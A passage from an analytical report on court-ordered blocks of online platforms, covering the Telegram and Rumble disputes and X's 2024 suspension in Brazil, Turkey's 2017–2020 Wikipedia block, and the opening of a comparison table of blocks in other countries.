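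Rumble clearly refused to comply when threatened, but it is less certain that it accepted a permanent loss of access, because the block may no longer be in force in late 2026.

### Why one complied and the other refused

| Date | Demand | Pressure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Telegram to block three accounts | No threatened block reported | None |
| February 2022 | Telegram to block dos Santos's accounts | 48-hour block threatened | Hid them in Brazil |
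| 8 March 2022 | Telegram to block a new account | Unclear | None; Telegram said it had missed the email |
| 17 March 2022 | Telegram to obey earlier orders and name a representative | Block ordered | Complied within three days |
| January 2023 | Telegram to block a politician's channel | Daily fine | Resisted |
| April 2023 | Telegram to supply user data | Fine, then a block | Said it could not recover the data |
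| May 2023 | Telegram to retract a message | 72-hour block threatened | Sent the retraction |
| February 2025 | Rumble to block one account and name a representative | Fine, then a block | Refused |

Telegram's record is the best evidence that the threat of a block made a difference. It complied under that threat in February and March 2022 and in May 2023, but resisted in January 2023, when it faced only a fine. The company, its owner and its Brazilian market were broadly the same throughout. However, there were only a few cases, and the demands differed. Blocking a congressman's channel may also have seemed harder to justify than blocking a fugitive's.

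Market size may help explain the difference between Telegram and Rumble, but it cannot fully explain it, because WhatsApp had more Brazilian users than either and still did not hand over messages. Congresso em Foco's *Bloqueio do Telegram pressiona votação do PL das Fake News* (2022) reported a lawmaker's view that no platform wants to lose the Brazilian market. Telegram had a great deal to lose because its app was on at least half the country's phones, while Rumble was a much smaller service there.

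The difficulty of complying explains that exception better. Telegram could delete a post in minutes, but it said that it could not recover the data that the court in Espírito Santo wanted, and WhatsApp would have had to redesign its encryption. Difficulty explains Rumble's refusal much less well, at least in terms of time and money, because blocking one account and hiring a lawyer would have been no harder for Rumble than for Telegram. A local representative also gives a judge someone within reach to fine or arrest, but Telegram accepted that risk.

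The owners' attitudes fit the outcomes most closely. Durov apologised and asked for time, while Pavlovski mocked the judge and went to an American court. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because what an owner says during a dispute partly reflects what he has already decided to do. Durov had also ignored Brazilian officials for years, so an observer in February 2022 could reasonably have predicted that he would refuse. Pavlovski may have found it easier to defy the court because he had less business in Brazil to protect, in which case his attitude and Rumble's market size are not separate explanations.

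Rumble's small size also makes it easier for a court to keep blocked than WhatsApp or Telegram was, but gives the company less reason to comply.

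## Court records: the suspension of X in Brazil, 2024

Brazilians lost access to X for more than five weeks in 2024. Justice Moraes ordered the block on 30 August and lifted it on 8 October, after the company complied with his demands. Senator Sergio Moro said X had 22 million users in Brazil when he opened a hearing on the economic damage from the block (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2024).

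Outsiders can follow this case more closely than the WhatsApp cases. Moraes made his order public, other justices published written votes on it, and X posted some of the earlier decisions.

### Nine accounts

The case involved Allan dos Santos, the blogger at the centre of the Telegram and Rumble disputes. An order of 18 August from the Supremo Tribunal Federal, which X later posted in English, summarises what the Federal Police had reported. In March 2024 dos Santos announced from the United States that he would expose, one by one, the police officers who worked on the court's investigations, and he asked his followers for the officers' names. Other people joined in. In July one account published photographs of an officer with his wife and young son, and somebody hung a stuffed monkey on the officer's car. Senator Marcos do Val posted the officer's picture with the word "WANTED", and about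 260,000 people saw it.

On 7 August Moraes gave X two hours to block nine accounts, including those of the senator and a teenage girl. X also had to stop any payments to the owners, supply their registration details and preserve what they had posted. It faced a penalty of R$50,000 a day if it disobeyed. Because the order was to block the entire accounts, it would also stop the owners from posting anything lawful on them. Moraes wrote that Google and Meta, which received similar orders for YouTube, Instagram and Facebook, obeyed on time.

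X received its order by email on the morning of 12 August and did nothing. Moraes then imposed the fine. His text dates the fine to 3 August, before the order that X had disobeyed, so he probably meant 13 August.

### The office closes

A court official tried to notify X's legal representative of the fine in person but could not find him, and the phone number on file did not work. One of X's lawyers said that he no longer represented the company. A press officer eventually named his successor, Rachel de Oliveira Villa Nova Conceição, but gave only an email address for her. The official emailed her and received no reply.

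On 16 August Moraes had X's lawyers notified instead and gave the company 24 hours to comply. If X refused, Conceição would personally owe R$20,000 a day on top of the company's fine, face arrest, and lose her position as the firm's administrator.

The same day, the STF's First Panel, a group of five justices that includes Moraes, unanimously rejected an appeal by X in a very similar case. The panel held that the company had no legal interest of its own in the accounts and so could not contest orders to block them. Moraes wrote that a company unhappy with an order should appeal under Brazilian law, but the panel had just ruled that X could not appeal this kind of order. The account owners had a better claim to appeal, but X was the one being fined.

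X announced on 17 August that it was closing its Brazilian operations immediately to protect its staff, who it said had no control over what the platform blocked. It also published the sealed order containing the threat of arrest. Moraes interpreted the announcement as a confession that X was closing the Brazilian firm to keep disobeying him. The closure both protected Conceição and removed the one person in the company whom the court could reach.

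On 18 August, Moraes froze the bank accounts and investments of X's Brazilian firm, its two foreign shareholders and Conceição, along with any property and vehicles they owned. He ordered the central bank to stop the three companies from moving money in or out of the country. He also ordered the payment company Stripe to hold X's funds and stop handling payments for monetised accounts. The court could tell X about the order only after these measures were in place. X then had 24 hours to name a new representative or face suspension.

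X named nobody, and Moraes repeated the demand on 28 August. The court delivered it in a post on X, a method that the OAB, Brazil's bar association, called unprecedented in the country. On the evening of the 29th, X announced that it would not obey. At 20:08 the court's staff recorded that the deadline had passed without an answer.

Brazil's prosecutor general, Paulo Gonet Branco, supported suspending X. He argued that a company could appeal against an order but could not treat it with contempt. He also cited a press report that Elon Musk, X's owner, had carried out hundreds of removal orders from India and Turkey without complaint. If that report is right, X objected to these orders or to this judge, not to government removal orders in general.

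### What the order required

The order of 30 August had three operative parts:

1. X had to stop functioning throughout Brazil until it met the three conditions of obeying every order in the case, paying its fines and naming a representative. Anatel had to arrange this at once.
2. Apple, Google, internet providers, phone companies and the operators of the main data lines had five days to obstruct the use of X, and the two app stores had to drop X and VPN apps.
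3. Any person or company that used a VPN or similar means to keep communicating on X faced a fine of R$50,000 a day, about US$9,000 at the time.

Moraes suspended the second part within hours, and the First Panel never ratified it. He had named seven VPN products as examples, including NordVPN and Proton VPN. People use VPN apps for many lawful purposes unrelated to X, such as connecting to an employer's network, and would have lost access to them over a dispute that did not involve them. After the suspension, users could still install VPN apps from the official stores but risked a very large fine if they used one to open X.

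The demand for a representative rested mainly on Brazil's Civil Code. A foreign company that the government authorises to operate in Brazil must keep someone there with power to settle any matter and receive court summonses. Without a representative, according to a commentary that Moraes quoted, anyone who sues the company has to send requests through foreign courts, which often makes the case impractical. It is less clear whether a website run from abroad operates in Brazil in this sense. Moraes mostly avoided this question by pointing to X's existing Brazilian firm, which promoted the platform and earned money from it. In his view, the foreign owners could do business in Brazil only through that firm, so they could not close it and keep doing business there.

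### Five votes and one reservation

The First Panel voted on 2 September in an online session, in which justices post their votes instead of debating. All five justices upheld the suspension, according to Agência Brasil's *Supreme Court upholds suspension of X in Brazil*. Flávio Dino based his vote on national sovereignty, arguing that only Brazilian courts decide what the laws in force in Brazil mean.

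Zanin (2024), whose vote secured the majority, gave the more technical reason that the Code of Civil Procedure lets judges order whatever coercive measures they need to make someone obey. He added that the Marco Civil provides for temporary suspension, though that reading of the law is disputed. He called his conclusions provisional and open to revision if the facts changed. According to the panel's summary of its ruling, the court ordered the block only after exhausting every other legal means.

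The fine for VPN users caused more difficulty because Moraes changed its wording between the order and the vote. The first version covered anyone who used technical means to continue communicating on X, and the second covered people who used them to defraud the court's decision. Cármen Lúcia (2024) took this to mean that VPNs remained legal and that the fine applied only to people who used one specifically to get round the suspension. Under that reading, a bank employee who works through a VPN all day would not be fined, but someone who used one to read about football on X still could be, because the order prohibited access to X.

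Luiz Fux accepted the suspension but thought the court could not indiscriminately fine people and companies that had taken no part in the case. According to a court filing by the Novo party, he made an exception for those who used X to circumvent the decision with statements against the constitutional order. Under his version, the football fan would probably not have been fined. The other four justices did not adopt it, and the fine stood.

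### The bar association and the Novo party

On 31 August, before the panel voted, the OAB had asked Moraes to reconsider the fine. It accepted that X had repeatedly disobeyed court orders and did not challenge the suspension, but it objected that a judge had invented an offence and its punishment, which in Brazil only a statute can do. It also said that the fine appeared to apply automatically, without anyone examining what a particular user had done or letting that user respond. The OAB added that R$50,000 could be wildly excessive for an ordinary person and that punishing users would not correct X's conduct. If Moraes kept the fine, the OAB wanted him to explain how the people fined could defend themselves.

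The best answer to these strong objections is in Cármen Lúcia's vote, where she treats the wrong as deliberately defeating a court order that everyone in the country had heard about. That reasoning justifies some penalty after a hearing, but it does not explain why a judge could set the same daily fine in advance for a student and a large company.

After the panel's ruling, the OAB took its objection to the STF in a separate constitutional action. Novo, a free-market party, had already brought one against the whole suspension, and both went to Justice Kassio Nunes Marques, who does not sit on the First Panel. According to Nunes Marques's summary in *Arguição de Descumprimento de Preceito Fundamental 1.188*, Novo called the block prior censorship and said it punished users who had broken no law, including people who earned a living through X. The party also accused Moraes of acting to contain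 his political critics shortly before the municipal elections.

On 4 September, Nunes Marques called the matter sensitive and thought the full court should decide it. He did not suspend the order. He gave the authorities involved, the government's lawyers and the prosecutor general five days to submit their views.

Gonet Branco (2024), in *Arguição de Descumprimento de Preceito Fundamental n. 1.188/DF*, advised dismissing both actions without considering whether the block was lawful. He reasoned that a decision by one panel of the STF is a decision of the STF itself, and can be challenged only through the appeals allowed within that case. Otherwise a party could lose a constitutional case in the STF and then file another there to overturn the result. This is a reasonable procedural argument, but it also meant that five of the eleven justices had settled a question affecting the whole country,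 and that outsiders such as the OAB had almost no way to get a ruling on their objections. The WhatsApp blocks had ended within a day or so because a higher court could lift them, but there was no court above the STF to lift this one.

Opinion outside the court was also divided. In the Italian legal commentary *Libertà di espressione o libertà di aggressione*, Citino describes one camp that saw the STF as defending the legal order against constant attack from authoritarian populists.

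### Starlink pays for X

On 24 August, six days before he ordered the block, Moraes made Starlink's two Brazilian firms jointly liable for X's fines and froze their assets. Starlink had no role in running X. It had about 150,000 Brazilian subscribers that spring, according to a news report he quoted.

Novo challenged the freeze on that ground. Brazilian law lets a court disregard the separation between two companies when someone has abused it, and the party argued that Moraes had neither shown such abuse nor followed the procedure for proving it. Novo also pointed out that the STF had yet to decide a similar question, whether a creditor with a judgment for unpaid wages could collect from another company in the group that had taken no part in the trial. It added that the army and public schools in remote areas depended on Starlink.

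Moraes answered that X and Starlink formed a "de facto economic group" under Musk's command. X's Brazilian firm had told the court that only the companies abroad controlled the platform, and Moraes concluded from this that the decision to disobey was Musk's. Musk also controlled SpaceX, which owned the Starlink satellites. Brazilian statute makes companies in the same group share liability for debts to workers, and Moraes cited rulings that had extended this shared liability to civil and tax cases.

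Moraes proved common control fairly well, despite some careless figures. For example, he listed Musk as owning 9.2 percent of the company that owned X while calling him its controlling shareholder. It is much less clear that common control was enough. Moraes treated the abuse as obvious because X had closed its Brazilian firm to escape the court. The closure is evidence that Musk abused that firm, but it does not show that he had hidden X's money in Starlink or used Starlink to avoid the orders. By Moraes's figures, other investors held nearly half of SpaceX's shares, so part of the cost fell on people who may have had no stake in X.

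The freeze also complicated the block, because Starlink at first refused to block X for its customers while its money was frozen. On 3 September it said that it would block X and continue to contest the freeze in court. Starlink had more to lose in Brazil than X did, because its customers there paid for subscriptions and it needed Anatel's authorisation, which ran until 2027, to serve them.

On 11 September Moraes ordered the transfer of R$18.35 million from the frozen accounts to the national treasury and released the rest, according to JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts* (2024). About R$11 million came from Starlink and R$7.3 million from X. The total is far more than a single fine of R$50,000 a day would reach in a month. Zanin mentions that the court raised the daily amount on 16 August, and the court may also have counted each account separately.

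### From refusal to compliance

X met none of the three conditions in the first two weeks of the block. In mid-September it became available again for two days through new network addresses, and Moraes fined it another R$10 million for this.

On 21 September X changed course and obeyed the orders to name a representative and suspend the accounts, Brasil de Fato reported. The representative seems to have been Conceição again, whom Moraes had threatened with arrest five weeks earlier. On 26 September X gave the court its documents and asked it to lift the suspension. Moraes refused the next day because X had not paid all the fines.

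X said on 1 October that it would pay, using its own money and none of Starlink's. Moraes had already ordered the release of the frozen accounts, but both companies told him that the banks had not complied, so he instructed the central bank to carry out the order immediately. On 4 October X reported that it had paid and asked again for access to be restored. It had sent the money to the wrong state bank, as Plantão 190 reported, and Moraes kept the block in place until the deposit reached the right one. The STF confirmed the payment on 7 October, and the prosecutor general supported X's return.

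Moraes lifted the suspension the next day and gave Anatel 24 hours to carry out the decision. PPC Land's *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts 39-day ban on X* counts the 39 days from the signing of the suspension order. Access returned gradually, and some providers did not fully restore it until 9 October, according to Global Voices' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down* (2024). Moraes wrote in his decision that X's return had depended only on its full compliance with Brazilian law and court rulings.

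The fines came to about R$28.6 million. The breakdown comes from A Gazeta do Acre's *Moraes autoriza X a voltar a operar no Brasil* (2024):

| Amount | Reason | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| R$18.35 million | Disobeying the court's earlier orders | Starlink (about R$11 million) and X (R$7.3 million), from frozen accounts |
| R$10 million | Returning during the suspension | X |
| R$300,000 | Leaving the firm without a representative | X, for a fine in Conceição's name |

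It is unclear who ultimately paid. A Gazeta do Acre includes Starlink's R$11 million in the total, but X had promised to pay without Starlink's money, and Plantão 190 describes the October deposit as the full R$28.6 million. If X deposited the whole sum itself, the court had collected the first R$18.35 million twice and owed Starlink a refund.

### Which pressure moved X

Moraes tried several kinds of pressure before the block, and X resisted all of them. The daily fine had no visible effect. The threat to arrest Conceição led X to close its office, which made the orders harder to enforce. When Moraes signed the suspension, X's assets had been frozen for twelve days and Starlink's for six, but the nine accounts were still online. X complied only after three weeks without most of its Brazilian audience.

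This makes the block the most likely cause. Brazil was X's largest market in Latin America (Sahmkow, 2024). Users were moving to Bluesky, a rival network, and X could expect fewer of them to return the longer they stayed there.

The timing leaves room for other explanations. Moraes imposed the R$10 million fine on 18 September, and X named its representative only three days later. By then the court had shown that it could collect such fines from Starlink, so X could no longer treat them as unenforceable. But this fine was for being available during the suspension, so X could have stopped it from growing by staying offline in Brazil, without blocking any of the nine accounts.

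The effect of the Starlink freeze is harder to judge. Moraes had ordered the accounts released ten days before X complied, which suggests that the freeze was not the deciding factor. But the companies said the release had not gone through, and Moraes could have frozen the accounts again in any case. Musk may have wanted to protect the satellite business from a long conflict with the country's highest court. The freeze probably helped change Starlink's mind about blocking X, or at least make the dispute more expensive for it.

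The documents show what the court did, what X did and when, but not why X gave in, which its lawyers would be unlikely to explain in a request to lift a block. Moraes kept the block, the fines and the asset freezes in force together, so nobody can confidently separate their effects. The case shows only that X withstood fines and frozen assets for weeks, then complied after the court added a long nationwide block. The STF's position also mattered a great deal, because the court could keep 22 million people off the service for as long as X held out, which a trial judge in Brazil probably could not have done.

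The X case also weakens the idea that an owner's attitude predicts the outcome. Musk at first vowed not to comply, as DW's *Brazil allows Musk's X to resume services in country* (2024) recalled, and in August he sounded much like Rumble's chief executive did six months later. But he had far more users in Brazil to lose than Rumble did. Complying was also technically trivial, unlike in WhatsApp's case, because X only had to block nine accounts, appoint a legal representative and pay its fines.

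The block was also meant to keep extremist material from voters. Most users were off X for nearly all of the municipal election campaign, since the first round took place on 6 October, two days before the platform returned. It is unclear whether this protected the election. The orders covered nine accounts, but the block also removed candidates, journalists and people who used X to argue with the extremists.

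### VPN users and Washington

No fine on an individual VPN user appears to have become public. The breakdown of the R$28.6 million includes only X, Starlink and Conceição. Enforcing the fine against ordinary readers would have been difficult because a VPN hides which sites they visit, but people who posted publicly under their own names were much easier to identify. The threat may still have discouraged some users, who would have had no fine to challenge in court.

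In July 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Moraes under a programme aimed at human rights abuse and corruption, which froze any assets he had in the United States and barred Americans from doing business with him. It lifted the sanctions in December. The Treasury accused him of detaining people for long periods without charge, of targeting Bolsonaro and other opponents, and of ordering American platforms to block hundreds of accounts. The dispute with X fits the last accusation, but it was only one part of the Treasury's complaint. Bolsonaro's trial is a more likely trigger for the sanctions than the suspension of X, because they came almost ten months after X had returned, while the STF was trying Bolsonaro over an alleged coup attempt with Moraes in charge of the case.

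The US Trade Representative opened an investigation into Brazil's trade practices the same month. One part concerned penalties on American social media companies that refused to remove political speech, and the X case is an obvious example. The rest dealt with matters unrelated to the block, such as electronic payments, ethanol tariffs, patents and illegal deforestation.

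## Court records: Wikipedia in Turkey, 2017–2020

Turkey's telecommunications regulator, BTK, blocked Wikipedia on 29 April 2017 at the request of the prime minister's office, and a judge in Ankara approved this administrative block later the same day. Many accounts leave out the regulator's role. For example, Bianet, a Turkish news site, reports that an Ankara court blocked the encyclopedia.

The block lasted 991 days, compared with 39 for X in Brazil. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, did not take down the articles the government objected to. Access returned in January 2020 because Turkey's Constitutional Court had found that the block violated freedom of expression.

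### Block first, judge second

In September 2014 parliament amended Turkey's internet law, Law 5651, to let the telecommunications authority block websites without a court order on grounds such as national security. The Constitutional Court annulled this power within a month. In March 2015 parliament replaced it with Article 8/A, which involves a judge, but often only after users have lost access. The Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights (2019) described this history in a submission to the European Court of Human Rights on the Wikipedia case.

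When the government asks for an urgent block under Article 8/A, the procedure has four steps:

1. The prime minister's office (since July 2018, the president's office) or a ministry asks BTK to act because waiting for a judge would be risky.
2. BTK issues the block, which has to take effect within four hours.
3. BTK sends its decision to a judge within 24 hours.
4. The judge rules within 48 hours. If the judge misses this deadline, the block lapses.

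The law permits blocking to protect life and property, national security, public order and public health, and to prevent crime. BTK can block a whole site if it is technically unable to block only the offending page. The commissioner pointed out that the law does not require BTK or the judge to consider what else users would lose.

The judge sits alone in a *criminal judgeship of peace*, a type of court that also decides on detention before trial. According to the commissioner, these judges checked only whether a request met the formal requirements, and their reasons were so formulaic that their decisions were interchangeable. Appeals went to another judge of the same rank, and after that the only recourse was the Constitutional Court. The commissioner's office had criticised the Turkish law since 2011, so she was hardly neutral, but the Wikipedia case fits her description well.

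### Two articles in English

On 28 April 2017 the security directorate of the prime minister's office asked BTK to act against two English Wikipedia articles, "State-sponsored terrorism" and "Foreign involvement in the Syrian Civil War". *Access to Wikipedia Reinstated in Turkey*, by Gürkaynak, Yıldız and colleagues, gives the web addresses, which link directly to the sections on Turkey. Those sections described Turkey as one of the main outside powers in the Syrian war and claimed that it supported opposition forces, including terrorist organisations. The directorate objected that the articles relied on unverified sources and used offensive language about Turkey, according to *Turkish Constitutional Court's Wikipedia decision* (Gültekin Várkonyi, 2020).

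The directorate first wanted Wikimedia to remove the material. If Wikimedia did not, BTK was to block the two pages or, if that was impossible, the whole site. The Constitutional Court of Turkey's *Selected Judgments 2019* (2021) sets out this sequence in its English version of the judgment.

Some details of the request remain unclear. The European Court of Human Rights' *Wikimedia Foundation, Inc. v. Turkey* (2019) mentions five web addresses instead of two. Verfassungsblog's *Why the Turkish Constitutional Court’s Wikipedia Decision is No Reason to Celebrate* gives the deadline for removal as four hours, while Gültekin Várkonyi, who also misdates the request to July, gives it as 14 hours. Either way, Wikimedia had less than two days to respond, because BTK blocked the site on the 29th.

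It is also unclear whether Wikimedia refused at that point or did not answer. CYRILLA's *The Case of Wikimedia Foundation Inc. and Others*, a short case summary, describes a refusal. But BTK said in January 2018 that it had sent Wikipedia an official warning and received no response, according to a statement quoted in MLSA's *Turkish Constitutional Court rules that Wikipedia ban violates free speech*.

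Wikimedia later told the Constitutional Court why it had contested the demand. It said that volunteers write Wikipedia and keep revising it, so no version of an article is final. It also said that nobody had told it which passages were unlawful or why, though the two articles together ran to more than 10,000 words with hundreds of citations. It argued that a state cannot claim the same protection for its reputation as a person can, and that people should be free to publish allegations on matters of public interest. These were objections of principle, since Wikimedia ran the servers that held the articles and could have deleted them.

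BTK blocked the whole site because its pages were encrypted. The Ministry of Justice correctly told the Constitutional Court that this made it technically impossible to block them individually.

The ministry's explanation does not justify blocking every language edition of Wikipedia. Each edition has its own site name, such as en.wikipedia.org for English and tr.wikipedia.org for Turkish, and providers can block by name. They could have blocked the English edition, which contained both articles, and left the Turkish one available.

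The ministry defended the block as proportionate because the Ankara judge had made it conditional. Wikimedia could end it at any time by removing the two texts. The block was partly a means of forcing Wikimedia to comply, much like the suspension of X in Brazil, and its length depended on how long Wikimedia refused to remove them.

### Rejected within days

Wikimedia, some Wikipedia users and a non-governmental organisation filed objections in Ankara to the block, and all of them lost. Strasbourg Observers' *The Calm Before the Storm* (2022), a commentary by an academic who was one of those users, reports that a second judge rejected the objections on 7 May. According to the European Court's summary, the original judge rejected Wikimedia's objection on 4 May. Both accounts could be right, because a Turkish judge who declines to change a decision after an objection can pass the objection to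 a colleague.

According to Gürkaynak and colleagues, the courts rejected the objection on the ground that the articles unjustly attacked Turkey's reputation and dignity and created the impression that it had helped start the Syrian war and given money and weapons to terrorists. The Constitutional Court noted that the appeal decision also justified the block as a measure under the state of emergency declared after the coup attempt of July 2016. Strasbourg Observers reports that the second judge gave no reasons, which seems to be an overstatement.

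Neither reason shows that the articles endangered anyone, and the first is not among the grounds listed in Article 8/A. A higher court could have noticed this quickly, but the only one available was the Constitutional Court. Wikimedia applied to it on 9 May 2017, ten days after the block began. Two academics and Punto 24, a journalists' platform, also applied.

### What the Constitutional Court decided

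The Constitutional Court ruled on 26 December 2019, sitting as a full court of 16 judges. It first decided who was entitled to complain. It dismissed Punto 24's application because the organisation had spoken for Wikipedia users in general and had not shown that the block affected it directly. It accepted that the two academics, who had used Wikipedia for years in their research and teaching, were entitled to complain, partly because the court considered that Wikipedia had no real alternative.

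The court had been much stricter in an earlier case about 615 blocked addresses, most of them personal social media accounts. Two users had complained that they could no longer read the material, but could not show that they had used those accounts or had lost an important source of information. An ordinary user in Turkey can therefore challenge the block of a major service more easily than the block of an obscure page. The two academics still got a ruling on their objections, which Brazil's bar association struggled to get in the X case.

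The court then rejected the argument about the state of emergency. Turkey's constitution permits unusual restrictions on rights during an emergency, but the court held that those restrictions must be aimed at ending the danger that caused the emergency. The dispute over Wikipedia had nothing to do with the coup attempt, so the ordinary rules applied.

Under those rules, a restriction on free expression must have a basis in law and serve a purpose the constitution allows, such as national security. It must also be necessary in a democratic society and proportionate to its purpose. To show that it is necessary, the authorities must give relevant and sufficient reasons why it meets a pressing social need. The court had applied these principles to Article 8/A in May 2019, in a case brought by the newspaper BirGün, and it now relied on that ruling.

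The Constitutional Court of Turkey's *Wikimedia Foundation Inc. and Others* (2020), a record of the case with a press release, summarises why the block failed this test:

- Article 8/A is an exceptional power for urgent cases. Neither BTK nor the judges had shown any urgency, or any causal link between the articles and a threat to security or public order.
- The appeal judge had relied on harm to the state's reputation without explaining how this came under the law. Reading the permitted grounds so broadly made the law unpredictable and could deter many other people from speaking.
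- The articles mainly repeated claims from Turkish and foreign news reports, and nearly all of those reports were still available online.
- Wikipedia warns its readers that its articles can be wrong or one-sided, and that a balanced text can take months or years of discussion.
- After the block, editors had rewritten both articles and removed many of the claims about Turkish support for radical groups. Users in Turkey could not take part in that work.
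- The block had no end date. An indefinite block on an entire website was clearly disproportionate.

The point about news reports is probably the most damaging to the government's case. If the claims were dangerous enough to justify blocking Wikipedia, it is hard to see why the news reports behind them were not blocked too. The rewriting of the articles is almost as damaging, because all of Wikipedia stayed blocked in Turkey even after much of what the government had complained about was gone.

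The court faulted the use of Article 8/A but left the article itself in force. According to Strasbourg Observers, the academics had also challenged the law itself and asked for a pilot judgment, a ruling that identifies a fault affecting many cases so that the authorities can correct it. The court did not take up the request. BTK therefore kept the power to block first and go to a judge afterwards, and could try to satisfy the court next time by giving better reasons.

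### Six judges disagreed

Ten judges voted to find a violation and six voted against. The dissenters thought the articles threatened national security and public order by presenting Turkey as having helped start the Syrian war, assisted terrorist organisations and traded oil with them. They also emphasised that the government had first asked Wikipedia to remove the texts, and that Wikipedia could have avoided the block by removing them.

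The dissenters were right that the authorities had tried a milder step before the block. But as Verfassungsblog points out, they did not establish that Wikimedia had any duty to delete the texts. They also argued that the articles may have been especially dangerous in 2017, but they offered no evidence for this and did not consider whether the danger still existed at the end of 2019. Their failure to consider the later danger is more serious than the lack of evidence, because the court was reviewing a block that had been in place for more than two and a half years.

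Verfassungsblog adds that President Erdoğan had appointed five of the six dissenters and that their opinion cited no earlier case. It cautions against concluding that he controlled the court, since he had appointed only six of its 16 members and those six did not always side with the government.

### How the block ended

The Constitutional Court did not unblock Wikipedia directly. It sent the case back to the Ankara judgeship for a retrial, with instructions to undo the violation. The authorities did nothing until the full judgment appeared in the Official Gazette, the state's legal journal, on 15 January 2020. That day the judgeship that had approved the block lifted it and BTK restored access, which OSCE (2020), a European security organisation with a media freedom office, welcomed. (Strasbourg Observers gives the length of the block as two years, eight months and 24 days, which is a week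 too long.)

Waiting for the decision to appear in the Official Gazette extended the block by 20 days. Turkey's constitution requires immediate publication of the court's decisions and makes them binding. Officials took this to mean that a decision has no force until it is published. According to Verfassungsblog, the text can support this reading, but adopting it was a choice, because nothing prevented officials from restoring the site as soon as the court announced the result. Their reading also made the end of the block depend on how quickly the court finished writing its reasons.

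By March 2022, people in Turkey were viewing Wikipedia and its sister projects more than 150 million times a month, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *European Court of Human Rights case dismissed after two years of access*, and 8,000 Turkish-speaking volunteers were editing the Turkish edition each month.

### The case in Strasbourg

Wikimedia had also applied to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg on 29 April 2019, exactly two years after the block began. It announced the application on 23 May, as Protothema's *Wikipedia takes Turkey to European Court of Human Rights* (2019) reported, so some accounts date the application to May. The European Court gave the case priority and sent both sides questions on 2 July. It asked whether an application to the Constitutional Court could still count as an effective remedy after more than two years without a ruling.

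This question put the Constitutional Court in a difficult position. People normally have to use the remedies in their own country before they can apply to the European Court of Human Rights. If the European Court had found the Turkish remedy ineffective, applicants in similar cases could have bypassed the Constitutional Court. By mid-October 2019 the Constitutional Court had written arguments from the ministry and the applicants, and it ruled ten weeks later.

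On 24 March 2022 a majority of the European Court's judges declared Wikimedia's application inadmissible. *Application declared inadmissible in the case concerning a blocking of Wikipedia website*, a summary of the decision, explains that the Constitutional Court had in substance acknowledged the violation and provided sufficient redress, so Wikimedia could no longer claim to be a victim. The European Court accepted that blocking in Turkey was a systemic problem, but found too little evidence that the Constitutional Court could not deal with it.

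The European Court also thought the delay was long, though not manifestly excessive, and warned national courts not to treat this as permission for similar delays. Wikimedia took the warning to mean that a similar delay might be excessive next time. This is possible, but the court set no time limit, so the next company to be blocked cannot know when its wait becomes unlawful.

### 961 days for a ruling

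The Constitutional Court took 961 days to rule on Wikimedia's application, nearly the whole length of the block. The commissioner argued in November 2019 that such delays deprive the right to free expression of its substance, even for applicants who eventually win. A judgment published in 2020 could not help a student who had needed Wikipedia for an exam in 2018. Because Wikipedia stayed blocked while the case was pending, the delay also gave the government most of what it could have gained by winning.

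The court had acted much faster in 2014. The authorities blocked Twitter on 20 March, ten days before local elections, and YouTube a week later, after leaked recordings that embarrassed the government had spread online. According to Strasbourg Observers, the Constitutional Court decided the Twitter case in ten days and the YouTube case in 45. It ruled for the applicants on 2 April and 29 May, and both services returned within days. The Twitter ruling still came three days after the vote.

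One reasonable defence of the court's timing in the Wikipedia case is its workload, which Verfassungsblog mentions as a possible explanation. The court was also slow with other blocking cases. BirGün applied in 2015 and waited until May 2019 for its judgment, and the commissioner mentions another applicant who waited four years. Wikimedia's case was fairly quick by comparison, which makes it less likely that the court singled it out for delay.

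The law was also different in 2014, before Article 8/A existed. The court may have wanted to use the BirGün case to settle how the article should work before applying it to a more sensitive case. That would fit the order of the 2019 rulings, but it would not explain why the BirGün case took so long.

These defences are incomplete. A busy court can decide which cases to take first, and a case that affects every internet user in the country has a strong claim to priority. The commissioner did not accept that caseload alone explained the delay. The court also finished the case less than six months after the European Court asked its questions, so the work did not require two and a half years.

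Verfassungsblog suggests that the Turkish court may have delayed politically sensitive cases to avoid government retaliation, then acted to avoid criticism from the European Court of Human Rights, though its author admits that this cannot be confirmed. The European Court's questions very probably hastened the ruling, but there is much less evidence about why the Turkish court had waited. Fear, a heavy caseload or both could explain the delay.

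### Roblox, Discord and the limits of the ruling

The judgment restored access to Wikipedia, but there is little sign that it changed how Turkey blocks other services. In March 2021 the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe body that checks whether states carry out the European Court's judgments, regretted that Law 5651 still allowed blocks on entire websites without anyone assessing whether they were proportionate. According to Strasbourg Observers, 63 separate decisions under Article 8/A targeted the news site Sendika.org between 2015 and 2020. Most of that period came before the Wikipedia judgment, so the figure is better evidence of the problem than of the judgment's effect.

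Two blocks in 2024 are better evidence. In August, a court in the southern city of Adana blocked Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, over content that prosecutors feared could lead to child abuse. In October, the Ankara 1st Criminal Judgeship of Peace, which had approved and later lifted the Wikipedia block, blocked the chat service Discord. Justice minister Yılmaz Tunç cited suspicions that some users had committed child sexual abuse and obscenity offences. Transport minister Abdulkadir Uraloğlu complained that Discord would not give the authorities information such as users' IP addresses.

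Both orders were better justified than the Wikipedia block, because protecting children from abuse is a far more concrete purpose than protecting the state's reputation. The judges in these cases also acted at the request of prosecutors. The Wikipedia judgment does not rule out a block that has convincing reasons and a clear time limit.

The orders shut out millions of people because of what some users had done, and neither had an end date. In 2019, the Constitutional Court had found an indefinite block on a whole website clearly disproportionate. The judges who issued the orders may have believed that child protection justified an exception, or they may have paid the ruling little attention. The commissioner had also warned in 2019 that judges at this level ignored the Constitutional Court's guidance on blocking and seemed to face no consequences for it.

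Turkish judges have continued to apply Law 5651 to new kinds of service, including the chatbot Grok in 2025. Roblox and Discord were still blocked in mid-2025, by which time Discord had been unavailable for much longer than the 45 days the Constitutional Court took to decide the YouTube case. It is uncertain whether either service remains blocked in late 2026.

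## Court records: Russia, India, Spain and Pakistan

Between 2016 and 2025, courts in Russia, India, Spain and Pakistan ordered blocks on LinkedIn, Telegram, TikTok and Proton Mail. Of the seven orders below, two seem never to have taken effect, one lasted more than two years, and one is apparently still in force.

| Service and court | Demand | Method | Time in force | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
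| LinkedIn, Moscow (2016) | Store Russians' data in Russia | Internet providers | Since November 2016 | None known |
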